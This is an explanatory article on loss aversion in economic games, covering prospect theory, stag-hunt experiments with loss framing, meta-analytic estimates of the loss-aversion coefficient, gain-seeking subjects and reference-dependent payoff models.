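# Loss aversion in economic games: the evidence, and how loss-averse players respond to costs

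## What is loss aversion, and what does it change in a game?

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it a central part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of choice under risk. Economists have since used it in models of pricing, auctions and pay, many of which are models of games. In economics, a game is any situation in which a person's payoff depends on others' choices as well as her own, such as an auction or a joint project that fails unless everyone contributes. Loss aversion can change how players respond to fees, prices, effort and penalties, because each of these may feel like a loss. Whether they do depends on the player's reference point, the outcome from which she measures gains and losses. That may be the money she already has, a target, or what she expected to get.

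### A game in one table

Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, gave students in Prague this two-player game. Each player picks Risky or Safe without seeing the other's choice. Payoffs are in Czech koruna (about 30 to the dollar), with the player's own payoff listed first.

| | He plays Risky | He plays Safe |
|---|---|---|
| She plays Risky | 80, 80 | 10, 50 |
| She plays Safe | 50, 10 | 50, 50 |

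A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. Her best response is Risky if he plays Risky, since 80 beats 50, and Safe if he plays Safe, since 50 beats 10. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, one where both play Risky and one where both play Safe. Game theorists call games with this structure stag hunts, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

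Players may also choose between strategies at random, with fixed probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. Suppose he plays Risky with probability p. Risky then gives her 80p + 10(1 − p) on average, and Safe gives her 50. These are equal when p = 4/7, or about 57%. If both players choose Risky with that probability, neither can do better by changing, so this is a third equilibrium. Mixing requires this kind of indifference. Dato, Grunewald and Müller (2015) point out in *Expectation-Based Loss Aversion and Strategic Interaction* that a standard player's expected utility is linear in the probabilities she puts on her own strategies, so if she will accept one mixture of them, she will accept any.

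A player who cares only about average money should choose Risky if she thinks her partner is more than 57% likely to do the same. In the experiment, 48% of the students chose Risky, so Safe had the higher average payoff.

Subtracting 60 from every number in the table leaves the threshold at 57%, because the 60 comes off both sides of the comparison. Game theorists usually assume that such a shift doesn't change behaviour. *Payoff Levels, Loss Avoidance, and Equilibrium Selection in Games with Multiple Equilibria* (2011), a report on stag-hunt experiments, treats this as an open empirical question when the payoffs are money rather than utilities. The shift turns some gains into losses, which can affect a loss-averse player's choices.

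### The value function

Expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk, is usually applied to a person's total wealth. Prospect theory applies to changes. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to data, a gain or loss of x from the reference point has the value

v(x) = x^α if x is a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is a loss.

The exponents α and β curve the function. When they are below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, so the difference between losing $100 and losing $110 feels smaller than the difference between losing nothing and losing $10. The loss-aversion coefficient λ measures how much steeper the function is for losses than for gains, and a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights that exaggerate small chances. For the even chances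 in the examples below, the weights on gains and losses are similar enough that the difference can be ignored.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponents and λ from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

Without curvature, a fair coin flip that loses 100 or wins G is worth ½G − ½ × 2 × 100 to someone with λ = 2. This is positive only if G is more than 200, so she is willing to accept the flip at 200 and refuses anything less. The students behaved much like this. The median student wanted a possible gain of 101 to accept an even chance of losing 50, 202 for a loss of 100, and 280 for a loss of 150. The fitted parameters match these answers a little less well than λ = 2 without curvature, since a λ of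 2.25 with an exponent of 0.88 implies a demand of about 251 against a loss of 100.

The stakes were hypothetical, and the students got a flat $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by saying that paid and unpaid subjects had given much the same answers in earlier work. But 25 students are a small sample from which to infer a constant of human psychology, and later estimates of λ vary widely.

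### Why it is not just risk aversion

A person who turns down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110 might simply dislike risk. In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from diminishing marginal utility. An extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, so the dollars she might win are worth less than those she might lose. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this cannot plausibly explain why people turn down small bets, because marginal utility would have to fall so fast that the theory would predict absurd choices about large ones.

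A rough version of the argument needs only arithmetic. Suppose she refuses the 100-or-110 flip at every level of wealth. Then the 110 dollars just above her current wealth are worth no more to her than the 100 just below it. Each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, so the top dollar of that range must be worth at most 10/11 of the bottom one. The value of a dollar therefore falls by at least one-eleventh with every $210 of wealth. Adding up the series, an unlimited fortune is worth no more to her than 210 × 11 = 2,310 dollars at today's value. Going down, dollars become more valuable by the same factor, so a loss of $1,680 (eight steps of 210) is as bad for her as losing about 2,400 dollars at today's value. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum, however large. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers that loss to $1,000.

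Nobody behaves like that, but plenty of people would refuse the small bet. Loss aversion explains the refusal without predicting the absurd behavior. With λ = 2 and no curvature, she turns down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, but accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining 2,100. Her value function has a kink at the reference point, which moves as her wealth changes, so she can refuse the small bet at any wealth level without extreme curvature.

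There have been two main replies to Rabin's result. One keeps expected utility but applies it to income instead of wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarizes Cox and Sadiraj's argument that the result is a problem for utility of wealth but not for utility of income. That seems right, but it gives up the part of the standard model at issue here, since a person who evaluates the income from each bet is already measuring outcomes from a starting point. The other reply would keep wealth and change how the model uses probabilities. This looks less promising, because Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

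Tversky and Kahneman tested this more directly by having students compare an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. To make up for the extra $30 they could lose, the median student wanted to win $62 more. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the fixed amounts, making the choice one between an even chance of winning $50 or $120 and an even chance of winning $20 or some larger amount. The median student now wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference. An extra $70 is far too little to change anyone's attitude to wealth that much, but it removed any chance of a loss.

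A person can be both risk-averse and loss-averse. The difference between the two is clearest when only gains are on offer. A loss-averse person with λ = 2 and no curvature is indifferent between a sure 100 and an even chance of 200 or nothing, while a risk-averse person takes the 100.

### Framing and loss avoidance

Framing means describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. For example, an experimenter can give each player 60 at the start and subtract 60 from every payoff, so that everyone leaves with what the original table would have given them. Subtracting 60 without the initial payment would not be framing, because it would leave the players poorer. A player who thinks only about final amounts will treat the original and reframed games alike, but one who regards the 60 as already theirs will see losses in the reframed game.

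Curvature alone can produce framing effects, which are often taken as evidence of loss aversion. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment valued an even chance of winning 200 at 76, and so would have preferred a sure 100. The median value for an even chance of losing 200 was −89, so the student would have preferred that gamble to a sure loss of 100. If someone is given 200 before the second choice, the final amounts are the same as in the first. λ plays no part in this reversal, because both options in the second choice involve only losses, so λ multiplies both and cancels. Learning about loss aversion requires choices that mix gains with losses.

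Loss avoidance is easier to confuse with loss aversion, and in games it can push the opposite way. Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, used the term for a rule about other people: players expect others to avoid strategies that always lose money. Rydval and Ortmann tested it on the table above with 60 taken off every payoff:

| | He plays Risky | He plays Safe |
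|---|---|---|
| She plays Risky | 20, 20 | −50, −10 |
| She plays Safe | −10, −50 | −10, −10 |

Safe now costs her 10 whatever he does. If she reasons that nobody knowingly picks a sure loss, she will expect him to play Risky, and should play it too. But loss aversion means she must be more confident that he will. Counting from zero with λ = 2, she feels the possible loss of 50 as 100 and the sure loss of 10 as 20, so Risky is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of his playing it is at least 67%, up from 57% without loss aversion.

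In the experiment, the share choosing Risky rose from 48% to 58%, so loss avoidance appears to have been the stronger effect. When Rydval and Ortmann tripled all the payoffs, 47.5% chose Risky both with and without losses in the table. They suggest that the prospect of losing 150 made loss aversion strong enough to cancel loss avoidance. They may be right, but loss aversion would then have to grow with the stakes, because with a constant λ, tripling every payoff leaves the 67% threshold unchanged. Rydval and Ortmann themselves cite an earlier study that tested for such growth, in which none was found.

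*Payoff Levels, Loss Avoidance, and Equilibrium Selection in Games with Multiple Equilibria* also distinguishes between avoiding a certain loss in favour of a possible gain and avoiding a possible loss in favour of a certain gain. The experiments gave strong evidence of the first and weaker evidence of the second, the one that resembles ordinary loss aversion.

### When losses depend on the other player

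In a coin flip, the odds are fixed and zero is a natural reference point for gains and losses. In a game, whether a player ends up with a loss depends on the other player's choice, and what she regards as a loss may depend on what she expected the other player to choose.

Every payoff in the original table is positive, so she faces no losses if she measures from zero. But she can guarantee herself 50 by playing Safe, and if she treats that 50 as already hers, ending up with 10 is a loss of 40. If she is confident that both players will play Risky, she may count on 80, and then even the safe 50 is a loss of 30. The table below gives the threshold for each case, again with λ = 2 and no curvature.

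| Reference point | Risky, if he plays Risky | Risky, if he plays Safe | Safe | How likely he must be to play Risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +80 | +10 | +50 | 57% |
| 50 | +30 | −40 | 0 | 73% |
| 60 | +20 | −50 | −10 | 67% |
| 80 | 0 | −70 | −30 | 57% |

The player, the money and λ are the same in every row. When the reference point is 0 or 80, all the outcomes lie on one side of it, so loss aversion doesn't affect her choice. When it is 50, loss aversion makes her much more cautious. The row for 60 reproduces the game with losses, because subtracting 60 from every payoff has the same effect as raising the reference point by 60. An experimenter who sees only her choice cannot easily tell a high λ from a different reference point.

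If reference points follow expectations, we can't write the pain of losing into the payoffs once and for all and then solve the game as usual, as Shalev (1997) explains in *Loss Aversion Equilibrium*. A player who knew all along that she would get 0 doesn't feel it as a loss. But if she took an even chance of 0 or 4, she had some reason to hope for more, so getting 0 hurts. No single number for that outcome can be right in both cases, because its value depends on what else might have happened, which in a game depends partly on the other player's strategy.

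Her belief about him affects both how likely she thinks each outcome is and the reference point from which she judges it. The same is true of his belief about her. A solution therefore has to find strategies and reference points that are consistent with each other. Theorists disagree about what the reference point should depend on. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2007), in *On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games*, compare a version in which it depends on the exact probabilities a player assigns to her opponent's strategies with one in which it depends only on which strategies she thinks possible. Dato and colleagues let it depend on what she expects to do herself, as well as on what she expects of her opponent.

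The choice matters less in games without risk. If nothing is left to chance and nobody randomizes, players who know what to expect face no surprises, and Dato and colleagues find the same equilibria as in the standard theory. Differences appear when outcomes are risky, and mixed strategies themselves create risk. *Expectation-based loss aversion and strategic interaction* (Dato, Grunewald and colleagues, 2017) shows that a game may then have no equilibrium, because some loss-averse players will refuse to randomize even between strategies they like equally well.

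Players also need to know more about each other than in the standard theory. In the stag hunt, a partner who counts from 50 needs to be 73% confident that the other player will play Risky before doing the same, and one who counts from 0 needs to be 57% confident. Even a player who is not loss-averse has to guess which kind of partner she has. Shalev assumes in his model that everyone knows everyone else's degree of loss aversion. He concedes that this may seem unrealistic, but argues that it is no more so than the usual assumption that players know each other's utilities.

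## How strong is loss aversion, and who has it?

The usual estimate is that losses count about twice as much as gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ (the weight on losses relative to gains) of 1.955. But about a third of the subjects in earlier experiments, and perhaps half of American adults, are gain-seeking, meaning they weigh gains more heavily than equal losses. Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure λ.

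### Measuring λ with gambles

The standard method of measuring loss aversion uses mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. Suppose an experimenter offers someone an even chance of winning some amount or losing $10, and raises the possible win until she accepts. If she starts accepting at $20, a gain of $20 just makes up for a loss of $10, so her λ is 2. Someone who starts accepting at $8 has a λ of 0.8.

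Experimenters often use a price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and the gamble improves from one row to the next. The row where a participant switches to the gamble shows roughly where her λ lies. Other experimenters ask a series of separate questions and find the λ that best fits all her answers. With either method, the choice of gambles limits what the experimenter can learn. If the worst gamble is an even chance of winning or losing $10, a gain-seeking person accepts every gamble, and so may someone with a λ of 1. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to offer gambles that lose money on average.

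The estimate of λ depends on the curvature of the value function. If the function has the same exponent for gains and losses, λ is the ratio of the win to the loss, raised to that exponent. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment wanted a possible gain of 202 to risk losing 100, which implies a λ of 2.02 without curvature but 1.86 with an exponent of 0.88. Experimenters therefore often add gambles with only gains, which λ does not affect, to measure the curvature separately.

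Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, the working-paper version of the same study, that λ depends on the unit of money if the exponents for gains and losses differ. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2 in dollars becomes 1.26 in cents, even though the person would make the same choices. Most estimates based on this kind of function avoid the problem by using the same exponent for both.

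### Measuring it with prices

People often want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to some participants and let others buy them. According to The Behavioral Scientist's glossary entry *Loss aversion*, the median owner in the first experiment asked for $5.25, while median buying prices were between $2.25 and $2.75. Repeated rounds of trading didn't close the gap.

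Loss aversion can explain this if owners see selling as losing a mug and buyers see buying as gaining one. Suppose gaining a mug is worth m dollars. Losing it then feels as bad as gaining λm dollars feels good, so an owner asks for at least λm. If a buyer sees the price as a gain she gives up, she will pay up to m. The selling price is then λ times the buying price, and the mug prices imply a λ between 1.9 and 2.3. But if she sees the price as a loss, she will pay only up to m/λ. The ratio is then λ squared, and the same prices imply a λ between 1.4 and 1.5.

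Brown and colleagues left price-gap studies out of their average because a price gap gives a λ only with assumptions like these. In many of these studies, the researchers had not intended to estimate λ, and Brown and colleagues did not want to impose their own assumptions on other people's work.

Loss aversion isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that it may reflect inertia, since keeping a mug or keeping one's money requires no action. Collins discusses this argument in *The case against loss aversion*, a review of their critique. Budgets also limit what buyers can offer but not what sellers can ask. Either could contribute to the gap, though a small reluctance to act seems unlikely to double the price of a mug.

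Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap between the prices people ask as sellers and offer as buyers came from misunderstanding how the experiment set prices. When they trained their subjects, gave them paid practice and kept their decisions anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011 and got the same result for mugs. But a gap remained for lotteries under the same procedures, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

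Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found a more serious problem with using prices to measure λ when they surveyed thousands of American adults for *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*. Most showed an endowment effect, but its size was unrelated to any of the measures of λ from gambles. Measurement error might hide a weak connection, but a person's mug prices still seem to be a poor guide to how she will treat gains and losses of money, which most economic games involve.

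### The average across studies

Brown and colleagues searched a database of academic papers in 2017 and got 1,547 results. They discarded 910 based on their titles and abstracts, read the rest, and asked other economists for unpublished work. The 150 papers they kept covered 71 countries and regions. About half of the studies in them used university populations, and slightly more than half were laboratory experiments.

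The estimates had a plain average of 1.97 and a median of 1.69, excluding duplicates that summarized the same data in two ways. About 94% of the estimates were above 1. Each estimate summarizes a whole sample, and a sample can average above 1 even if many of its members are gain-seeking, so this doesn't mean that 94% of people are loss-averse.

To get a better average, Brown and colleagues used a three-level model. Each reported estimate differs from a true value by a sampling error, and the estimate's standard error indicates how large that error is likely to be. The true values within a paper vary around that paper's average, and the papers' averages vary around an overall average. Fitting the model pulls imprecise outliers toward the average. In a simpler version with an average of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 0.75, a reported λ of 4 with a standard error of 0.75 is adjusted to about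 2.9, while the same λ with a standard error of 0.1 stays close to 4. Grouping estimates by paper also prevents one paper's 53 estimates from counting as 53 independent studies.

In the published version, Brown and colleagues give a 95% probability that the overall average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual papers vary much more. The standard deviation between papers was about 0.74, so under the model's skewed distribution, about 95% of papers would have averages between roughly 0.9 and 3.8. Differences in subjects, methods, rewards and definitions together explained only 14% of the variation. Field experiments tended to give higher values than laboratory ones, and samples of the general population higher values than students.

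Estimates of loss aversion also depend on whether researchers report the mean or the median. In the 85 cases where Brown and colleagues had both for the individual λs in a sample, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A few people with very high λs can pull up the mean, so the typical subject is less loss-averse than the mean suggests.

Selective reporting could have inflated the average further, if researchers who found little or no loss aversion were less likely to publish. Without such selection, we'd expect imprecise estimates to scatter evenly around the average, but many were far above it and hardly any far below. Some of this asymmetry could arise without selection, because λ can't be below 0 but has no upper limit. The medians, which extreme individuals affect less, were also less lopsided.

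There was also a cluster of very precise estimates with low λs. Brown and colleagues think the most likely reason is mechanical, because λs between 0 and 1 have little room to vary and so have small standard errors. The cluster could instead mean that the true λ is about 1 and that journals favoured imprecise studies with higher values. But they note that it appears only among papers that report standard errors directly, which editors had no obvious reason to treat differently. If they are right, weighting by precision gives low estimates too much influence and pulls the average down.

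Estimates in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than in published ones, which would put them at around 1.7, though the difference could be due to chance. According to The Behavioral Scientist, a correction for selective reporting in the published version gives a similar figure, about 1.74. For the average in this literature, about 1.7 is probably a safer figure than 2.

Earlier meta-analyses found less loss aversion. Brown and colleagues report that Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) combined 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose between brands and got 1.49, or 1.73 after accounting for differences between studies. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 19 datasets, which came from published experiments with mixed gambles for which they could obtain the raw data. They fitted the same model to every dataset instead of using each paper's own estimate. According to The Behavioral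 Scientist, the confidence interval included 1 in 12 of the 19 datasets.

Using one model for every dataset prevents researchers from choosing the specification that gives the most loss aversion. But 19 datasets are few, and Walasek and colleagues excluded studies that adapted their questions to each person's previous answers. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the selection of studies and how much from the common model.

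### Gain-seekers

Chapman and colleagues offered 1,000 American adults a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The gamble loses a dollar on average, so anyone who is loss-averse, or who cares only about the average payoff, should refuse it. About 60% accepted, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who tried to predict these results guessed 31% on average for the students, which was close, but 30% for the general population. Only 10% of the economists said they would accept the gamble themselves.

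Only 39% of the adults from the general population preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of students, even though the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. The adults were therefore more cautious than the students when there was nothing to lose, so enjoyment of gambling alone does not explain why they were less cautious when they could lose money.

To estimate each person's λ, Chapman and colleagues used a program that chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, to learn as much as possible about their λ and curvature. After 20 questions, it classified 57% of the adults and 32% of the students as gain-seeking, which they call "loss tolerant". About a third of the adults had a λ below 0.57 and a third above 1.23. A ten-question version, which they also used in an earlier survey of 2,000 adults, classified between 47% and 55% of adults and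 between 16% and 22% of students as gain-seeking.

Earlier research had also found gain-seekers. They made up an average of 33% of participants in eleven studies that reported λ for each person, mostly students or other laboratory subjects. In 2023, another team found 43% in a representative sample. Many researchers may have overlooked gain-seekers because they looked at averages.

Some answers look careless, since nearly 40% of the adults accepted at least one 50-50 gamble in which they could lose more than twice what they could win. But dropping everyone who failed an attention check only reduced the gain-seeking share to 53%. Of those classified as gain-seeking in one survey, 71% got the same classification in another about six months later. Gain-seeking people also reported more gambling and held a larger share of their savings in stocks. These relationships were weak, but random answers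 would not produce them.

Participants may also not have seen their losses as real losses, because they paid them out of money they had received at the start of the task. They may have thought of losing $12 from an initial $15 as gaining $3. Chapman and colleagues tested this with a model that counts every outcome as a gain. It correctly predicted 59% of choices in the 20-question task, compared with 74% for a model that counts gains and losses from zero. They also tried several other reference points, and at least 41% of people were classified as gain-seeking under each one.

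Earlier studies found far fewer gain-seekers partly because they mostly used students. In the survey, people who scored higher on reasoning tests were more loss-averse, as were people with more education. Among college-educated adults under 35, only 31% were gain-seeking, about the same as among the students. Gain-seekers had also had more financial setbacks recently. Chapman and colleagues suggest that repeated losses may make people less sensitive to further ones, but the causation could run the other way, since people who don't mind losses may take risks that lead to more of them.

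This doesn't explain why Brown and colleagues found higher λs in general-population samples than among students, but the questions in earlier surveys may. Chapman and colleagues give the example of a large 2011 survey with a median λ of 2.38. Its participants faced 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so they had little opportunity to show that they were gain-seeking. In two Dutch surveys, researchers could estimate λ for fewer than 30% of participants, because the rest had chosen options that were clearly worse than the alternative.

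### Is loss aversion general?

Gal and Rucker's criticism goes well beyond the endowment effect. They concluded that the evidence did not show that losses have more impact than gains on balance, and that the relative weight of the two depends on the context. In one of the replies published in the same issue, Simonson and Kivetz thought this conclusion was overstated, but agreed that loss aversion is less robust and universal than people often assume.

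In 2020, Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann published the reply with the most data, estimating λ for about 17,700 people. According to the Behavioral Scientist, the average λ was above 1 in every sample, and the median was 2 in each of four large surveys of American households. Older people were more loss-averse, and people with more knowledge or experience of the kind of decision involved were less so.

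A median λ of 2 is hard to reconcile with half of American adults having a λ below 1. The effects of expertise also seem to differ across studies, since Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among the better educated, though general education is not the same as knowing about a particular product or investment. Two other criticisms, about the size of the stakes and the set of gambles, may help explain the gap between the estimates.

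The psychologists Eldad Yechiam and Eyal Ert have questioned whether people overweight small losses. In a 2019 review, Yechiam argued that the original studies had found loss aversion for very large losses but often not for smaller ones. Some of Mrkva and colleagues' own evidence supports this. In their smallest gamble, which offered a win of €6, 360 German-speaking adults had an average λ of only about 1.1, and about half showed no loss aversion.

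According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) reproduced Mrkva and colleagues' results with the original method but found no loss aversion for small amounts in five further studies with 2,001 participants. In these studies the gains and losses covered the same range and appeared in random order. Mrkva and colleagues argue that loss aversion is real but varies with the circumstances, including the stakes. They may well be right, but that gives little reason to expect loss aversion in laboratory games where players can lose only a few dollars. If λ does grow with the stakes, Rydval and Ortmann's explanation of what happened when they tripled the payoffs in their stag hunt becomes more plausible.

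The set of gambles may affect how loss-averse people appear, because they may judge an amount by comparing it with others they have recently seen. Many experiments offer gains of up to $40 but losses of up to $20. A $20 loss is then the worst on offer, while a $20 gain is middling, so the loss may seem larger. Walasek and Stewart (2015) varied the ranges and found that loss aversion disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when losses had the wider range.

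Quentin André and Bart de Langhe replied in 2021 that this comparison was invalid because Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different gambles in each condition. When they used only the gambles that all the conditions shared, the pattern disappeared. This is a strong objection to the claim that the range changes people's underlying preferences. It also suggests that λs are harder to compare across studies, because the same preferences can produce different estimates when the gambles differ.

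According to The Behavioral Scientist, Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed part of the broader literature in 2025 and found an average λ of about 1.07 in studies where gains and losses covered the same range and came in no particular order. That average was not reliably different from 1. This is the best recent evidence against a general λ of 2. But equal ranges are no more natural than unequal ones, and we would also expect an average near 1 from a mixture of loss-averse and gain-seeking people. Chapman and colleagues, whose questions included many gambles with larger losses than gains, still found that over 40% of adults were loss-averse.

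### The average player

Most experiments on games use students and small stakes. Judging by the studies above, loss aversion is more common among students and weaker when stakes are small. If a third of subjects are gain-seeking, as in the earlier studies of individuals, 56% of randomly matched pairs and 80% of randomly matched groups of four will include at least one gain-seeker.

This can matter even when the average λ is exactly 2. Take the original stag hunt, in which Risky pays 80 if the other player also chooses it and 10 if not, while Safe always pays 50. Suppose everyone measures gains and losses from 50, with no curvature. A player who thinks her partner will choose Risky with probability p weighs a gain of 30 with probability p against a loss of 40 with probability 1 − p. She should choose Risky if p is at least 40λ/(30 + 40λ), which gives the earlier threshold of 73% when λ is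 2.

Suppose that half the players have a λ of 0.5 and the other half a λ of 3.5. The average is still 2, but the first group needs p to be at least 40% to choose Risky, and the second needs it to be at least 82%. If everyone expects half the players to choose Risky, the gain-seekers will choose it and the loss-averse players won't, so the expectation is correct. If everyone had a λ of 2, the same expectation would lead every player to choose Safe.

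## How is loss aversion written into a payoff?

To calculate a player's payoff, a modeller needs her λ and a rule for which outcomes count as losses. Economists have used three main kinds of rule. The simplest fixes in advance a reference point, below which outcomes count as losses. Another sets the reference point equal to the value of the gamble. In the third, which Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed, the player compares each outcome with everything she had expected might happen.

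The choice of rule can matter as much as λ does. A person with no loss aversion and no curvature would be indifferent between an even chance of 0 or 4 and a sure 2, so 2 is the gamble's certainty equivalent for her. If she instead has λ = 2 and still no curvature, the three kinds of model put the certainty equivalent anywhere between 1 and 2.

### A fixed reference point

Let x be the material utility of an outcome, meaning its value before any comparison, and let r be the reference point. The simplest loss-averse payoff is

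v(x; r) = x if x ≥ r, and v(x; r) = x − (λ − 1)(r − x) if x < r.

Below r, each unit she loses lowers her payoff by 1 because she has less and by another λ − 1 because it feels like a loss, for a total of λ. Economists call this kinked utility because the slope changes abruptly at r. Shalev uses the same function, but his λ measures only the extra drop from the feeling of loss, so it is 0 for someone who is not loss-averse.

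Suppose r is 2, the gamble's average. The 4 is worth 4 to her and the 0 is worth 0 − 2 = −2, so the gamble is worth 1 on average. A sure 1.5 is also worth 1, because it falls 0.5 below r and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Her certainty equivalent is therefore 1.5. If r is 0 or 4, every outcome lies on one side of r, and her certainty equivalent returns to 2. Its lowest value is 4/3, when r is 4/3.

This is the easiest kind of model to use, but it doesn't specify r. A modeller who picks r after seeing the data can explain any certainty equivalent between 4/3 and 2 without changing λ.

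### The gamble's own value

One way to remove this freedom is to assume that people are disappointed by any outcome that is worse than the gamble was worth to them. Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, built a theory of this kind with only one more parameter than expected utility, β. The value V of a gamble is a weighted average of the utilities u of its outcomes, in which disappointing outcomes get extra weight:

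V = [sum of p × u for outcomes above V + (1 + β) × sum of p × u for the rest] ÷ [1 + β × total probability of the rest].

Here p is the probability of each outcome. When β is 0, the formula reduces to expected utility. V appears on both sides of the formula, so we have to solve for it. In the example, β = 1 gives V = (½ × 4 + 2 × ½ × 0) ÷ (1 + ½) = 4/3.

Shalev gets the same answer by requiring the reference point r in the kinked function to equal the gamble's average value. Then r = ½ × 4 + ½ × (0 − r), so r is again 4/3. Gul's β and Shalev's λ both equal the standard λ minus 1.

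The definition looks circular, since a person seems to need the gamble's value to calculate it. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) gets around this by showing that, when β is positive, Gul's formula ranks gambles by the lowest certainty equivalent that any possible reference point would give. In the example this is 4/3, the bottom of the range for a fixed r. She therefore behaves as if she valued the gamble from every possible reference point and used the lowest result.

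Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, connected the theory to asymmetric least squares, a statistical method that penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other. For the gamble here, V is the number that minimizes ½ × 2 × V² + ½ × (4 − V)², which is 4/3. The factor of 2 makes the disappointing outcome count double.

A model of this kind leaves only β and the utility function to estimate, but it rules out any effect of what the player expected before she chose. A player who had expected 4 values the gamble exactly as much as one who had expected nothing, which seems unrealistic if the outcome follows soon after the choice.

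### Comparing each outcome with each expectation

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, let the reference point be a whole set of expected outcomes with their probabilities. Someone who expects either $0 or $100 and gets $50 then has mixed feelings, because $50 is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100. If she expected the lottery G and gets the lottery F, her utility is

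U(F|G) = Σₓ f(x)m(x) + Σₓ Σᵧ f(x)g(y)μ(m(x) − m(y)).

In this formula, x is an outcome she may get and y is an outcome she expected, with probabilities f(x) and g(y). The function m gives the material utility of an outcome, so the first sum is ordinary expected utility. The second sum, gain-loss utility, compares every x with every y and weights each comparison by the product of their probabilities. Most applications set μ(z) to ηz for a gain and ηλz for a loss, where η is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to material utility.

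Suppose η is 1 and λ is 2, and she expected the gamble and takes it. Half the time, she compares an outcome with itself and feels no gain or loss. A quarter of the time she compares 4 with 0, which is a gain of 4, and a quarter of the time she compares 0 with 4, which is a loss that counts as 8. Her average gain-loss utility is therefore 1 − 2 = −1, and adding the average material utility of 2 gives a total of 1. A sure 1 that she fully expected is just as good, because it involves no gain or loss.

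This is less than the 4/3 from Gul's theory because the average shortfall is larger. In Gul's theory she falls short by 4/3 half the time, an average of 2/3, while here she falls short by 4 a quarter of the time, an average of 1. With these parameters, each unit of average shortfall lowers the gamble's value by one unit from its mean of 2.

The result also depends on comparing every outcome with every outcome the person expected. In an earlier model by Robert Sugden, people compare what they got with what the lottery they expected would have paid in the same circumstances. A person who expected a gamble and took it would then never feel a loss, and the even chance of 0 or 4 would be worth 2. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is unrealistic, since people are often disappointed by a bad result from a gamble they meant to take.

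### When expectations adjust

The calculation above assumed that she expected whichever option she ended up with. Whether this is reasonable depends on when she makes the choice, and Kőszegi and Rabin use different solution concepts for different timings.

A personal equilibrium is a plan that a player is willing to carry out once she expects to carry it out. F is a personal equilibrium if U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F) for every alternative F′, where her expectations stay at F when she considers switching. There may be several such plans, and the preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest expected utility, U(F|F). A choice-acclimating equilibrium is the best choice for a player who knows that her expectations will adjust to whatever she chooses. It requires U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F′) for every alternative F′.

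Suppose she can have either the gamble or a sure amount c, still with η = 1 and λ = 2. If she expects the gamble, she compares c with 0 and with 4, giving each comparison a weight of ½. Taking c is worth c + ½c − ½ × 2 × (4 − c) = 2.5c − 4. Keeping the gamble is worth 1, so she keeps it as long as c is no more than 2. Because she expected risk, she is as willing to gamble as someone who is not loss-averse.

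If she expects c instead, switching to the gamble is worth 2 + ½(4 − c) − ½ × 2c = 4 − 1.5c. Keeping c is worth c, so she keeps it if c is at least 1.6. Both plans are therefore personal equilibria when c is between 1.6 and 2. The sure amount is the preferred personal equilibrium because it is worth at least 1.6 to her in advance, while the gamble is worth 1.

When the sure amount c is 1.5, planning to take it would make her better off than planning to gamble, but she can't rely on herself to follow through. Once she expects 1.5, the gamble is worth 1.75 to her, so she would switch to it at the last moment. Taking the gamble is then her only personal equilibrium. If she could commit early enough for her expectations to adjust, she would take any sure amount above 1.

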